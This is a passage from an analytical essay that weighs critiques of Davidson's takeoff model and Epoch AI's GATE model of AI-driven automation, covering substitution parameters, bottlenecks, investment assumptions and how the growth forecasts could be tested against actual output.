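Critics object that the result comes from changing only the gap, when the same practical difficulties that slow takeoff might also make unautomated tasks a tighter bottleneck. If a user of the online version widens the gap from four to seven orders of magnitude, lowers ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25, and stops runtime compute from making up for less training, full automation comes later instead of sooner, even though the training requirement is the same. Because all three settings change at once, we can't tell from this run how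 much of the reversal is due to ρ.

Davidson's conclusion is correct as he states it, with other things held equal. His simulations correlate some parameters. A high training requirement, for example, tends to come with a wide gap and slower growth in investment. But the main correlations he describes don't link the gap to ρ, which is the link the critics have in mind.

### Which results follow from the assumptions

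Critics make a similar point about Davidson's claim that takeoff can't last for decades unless full automation is very hard to achieve. If good training data ran short after AI had automated the first easy tasks, progress could stall and investors could lose interest, even if full automation needed only a moderate amount of compute. The FTM doesn't model training data, and it assumes that investment keeps growing once investors have recognised AI's potential. Davidson acknowledges both limitations, and they are part of the reason he would lengthen the simulated takeoff times by about 30%, but that correction is too small to account for a long stall.

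Benzell and Fradkin think the curve GATE uses to turn compute into automation is arbitrary. They question the model's use of a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. They doubt that anyone could estimate how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus, though they admit that macroeconomists routinely make this kind of assumption. They also point out that automating a task doesn't always save labour. For example, software transcribes their podcast, but without it they probably wouldn't have made a transcript.

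GATE has a Baumol effect between tasks, but other critics say it underestimates the effect because it has only one consumer good. In a real economy, people might spend more and more of their income on things AI can't make cheaper. However, GATE's equations would be the same if each task produced its own good and people's demand for those goods had the same CES form. The objection has more force if some services are much harder to replace than others, which one value of ρ can't represent. The *GATE* paper lists links between different goods among the bottlenecks it leaves out.

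Epoch AI replies that critics disagree about which way the model errs. Sceptics want it to include robots, market power and slower adoption, while some AI researchers want it to include faster software progress and growth in general technology. Errors in opposite directions need not cancel, however. Epoch also worries that adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal would fix the model's answer in advance. This worry is reasonable, but leaving bottlenecks out also affects the answer.

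The same applies to Epoch's suggestion that the world may be investing too little in AI. Epoch takes the planner's $25 trillion investment as some evidence for this, because full automation could capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that workers earn. But it also admits that it can't identify the main reason actual investment is so different, and that investors may see something the model leaves out. Until that reason is known, the gap is at least as much a reason to doubt the model as to doubt investors.

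### Comparing the forecasts with actual growth

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year on average, the baseline that *GATE* uses. If output is $110 trillion, 3% growth adds $3.3 trillion in a year, while 23% growth would add $25 trillion. The forecast for 2027 is very likely to be far off, though nobody can check it yet.

Growth of around 3% in 2027 would be evidence against GATE's default settings taken together, and especially against the planner's perfect foresight. It would provide little evidence about ρ or the Cobb-Douglas link, because if companies never make the enormous investments that the simulation predicts, they never train the AI needed to test the production function. The test would be fairer if the parameters were first adjusted to match current spending on compute, as the *GATE* paper suggests. The paper also proposes a version of the model with markets, where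 interest rates would reflect expectations about AI and could allow an earlier test.

A typical FTM simulation would show ordinary growth in 2027, because the median date for full automation is in the 2040s. Davidson's median doubling time for output corresponds to growth of 3.3% a year ten years before full automation, 8.6% five years before, and about 33% two years before. Ordinary growth that year would be some evidence against the fastest tenth of simulations, which reach full automation before 2030, though slow adoption could hold growth down even in those.

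Slow growth would be evidence against the production functions themselves if AI had clearly taken over a large share of tasks within a few years, businesses were using it widely, and output still grew at 3% a year. The evidence would be much weaker if automation took a decade. At a ρ of −5, going from 10% to 30% automation over ten years adds at most two percentage points to annual growth, which other changes in the economy could easily hide.

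More cautious forecasts will be even harder to tell apart. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme paths to 2030, in which displaced workers must search for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Such an outcome would clearly contradict GATE's default path, but it would fit both a world in which AI never automates most work and one in which the FTM's takeoff begins in the late 2030s.
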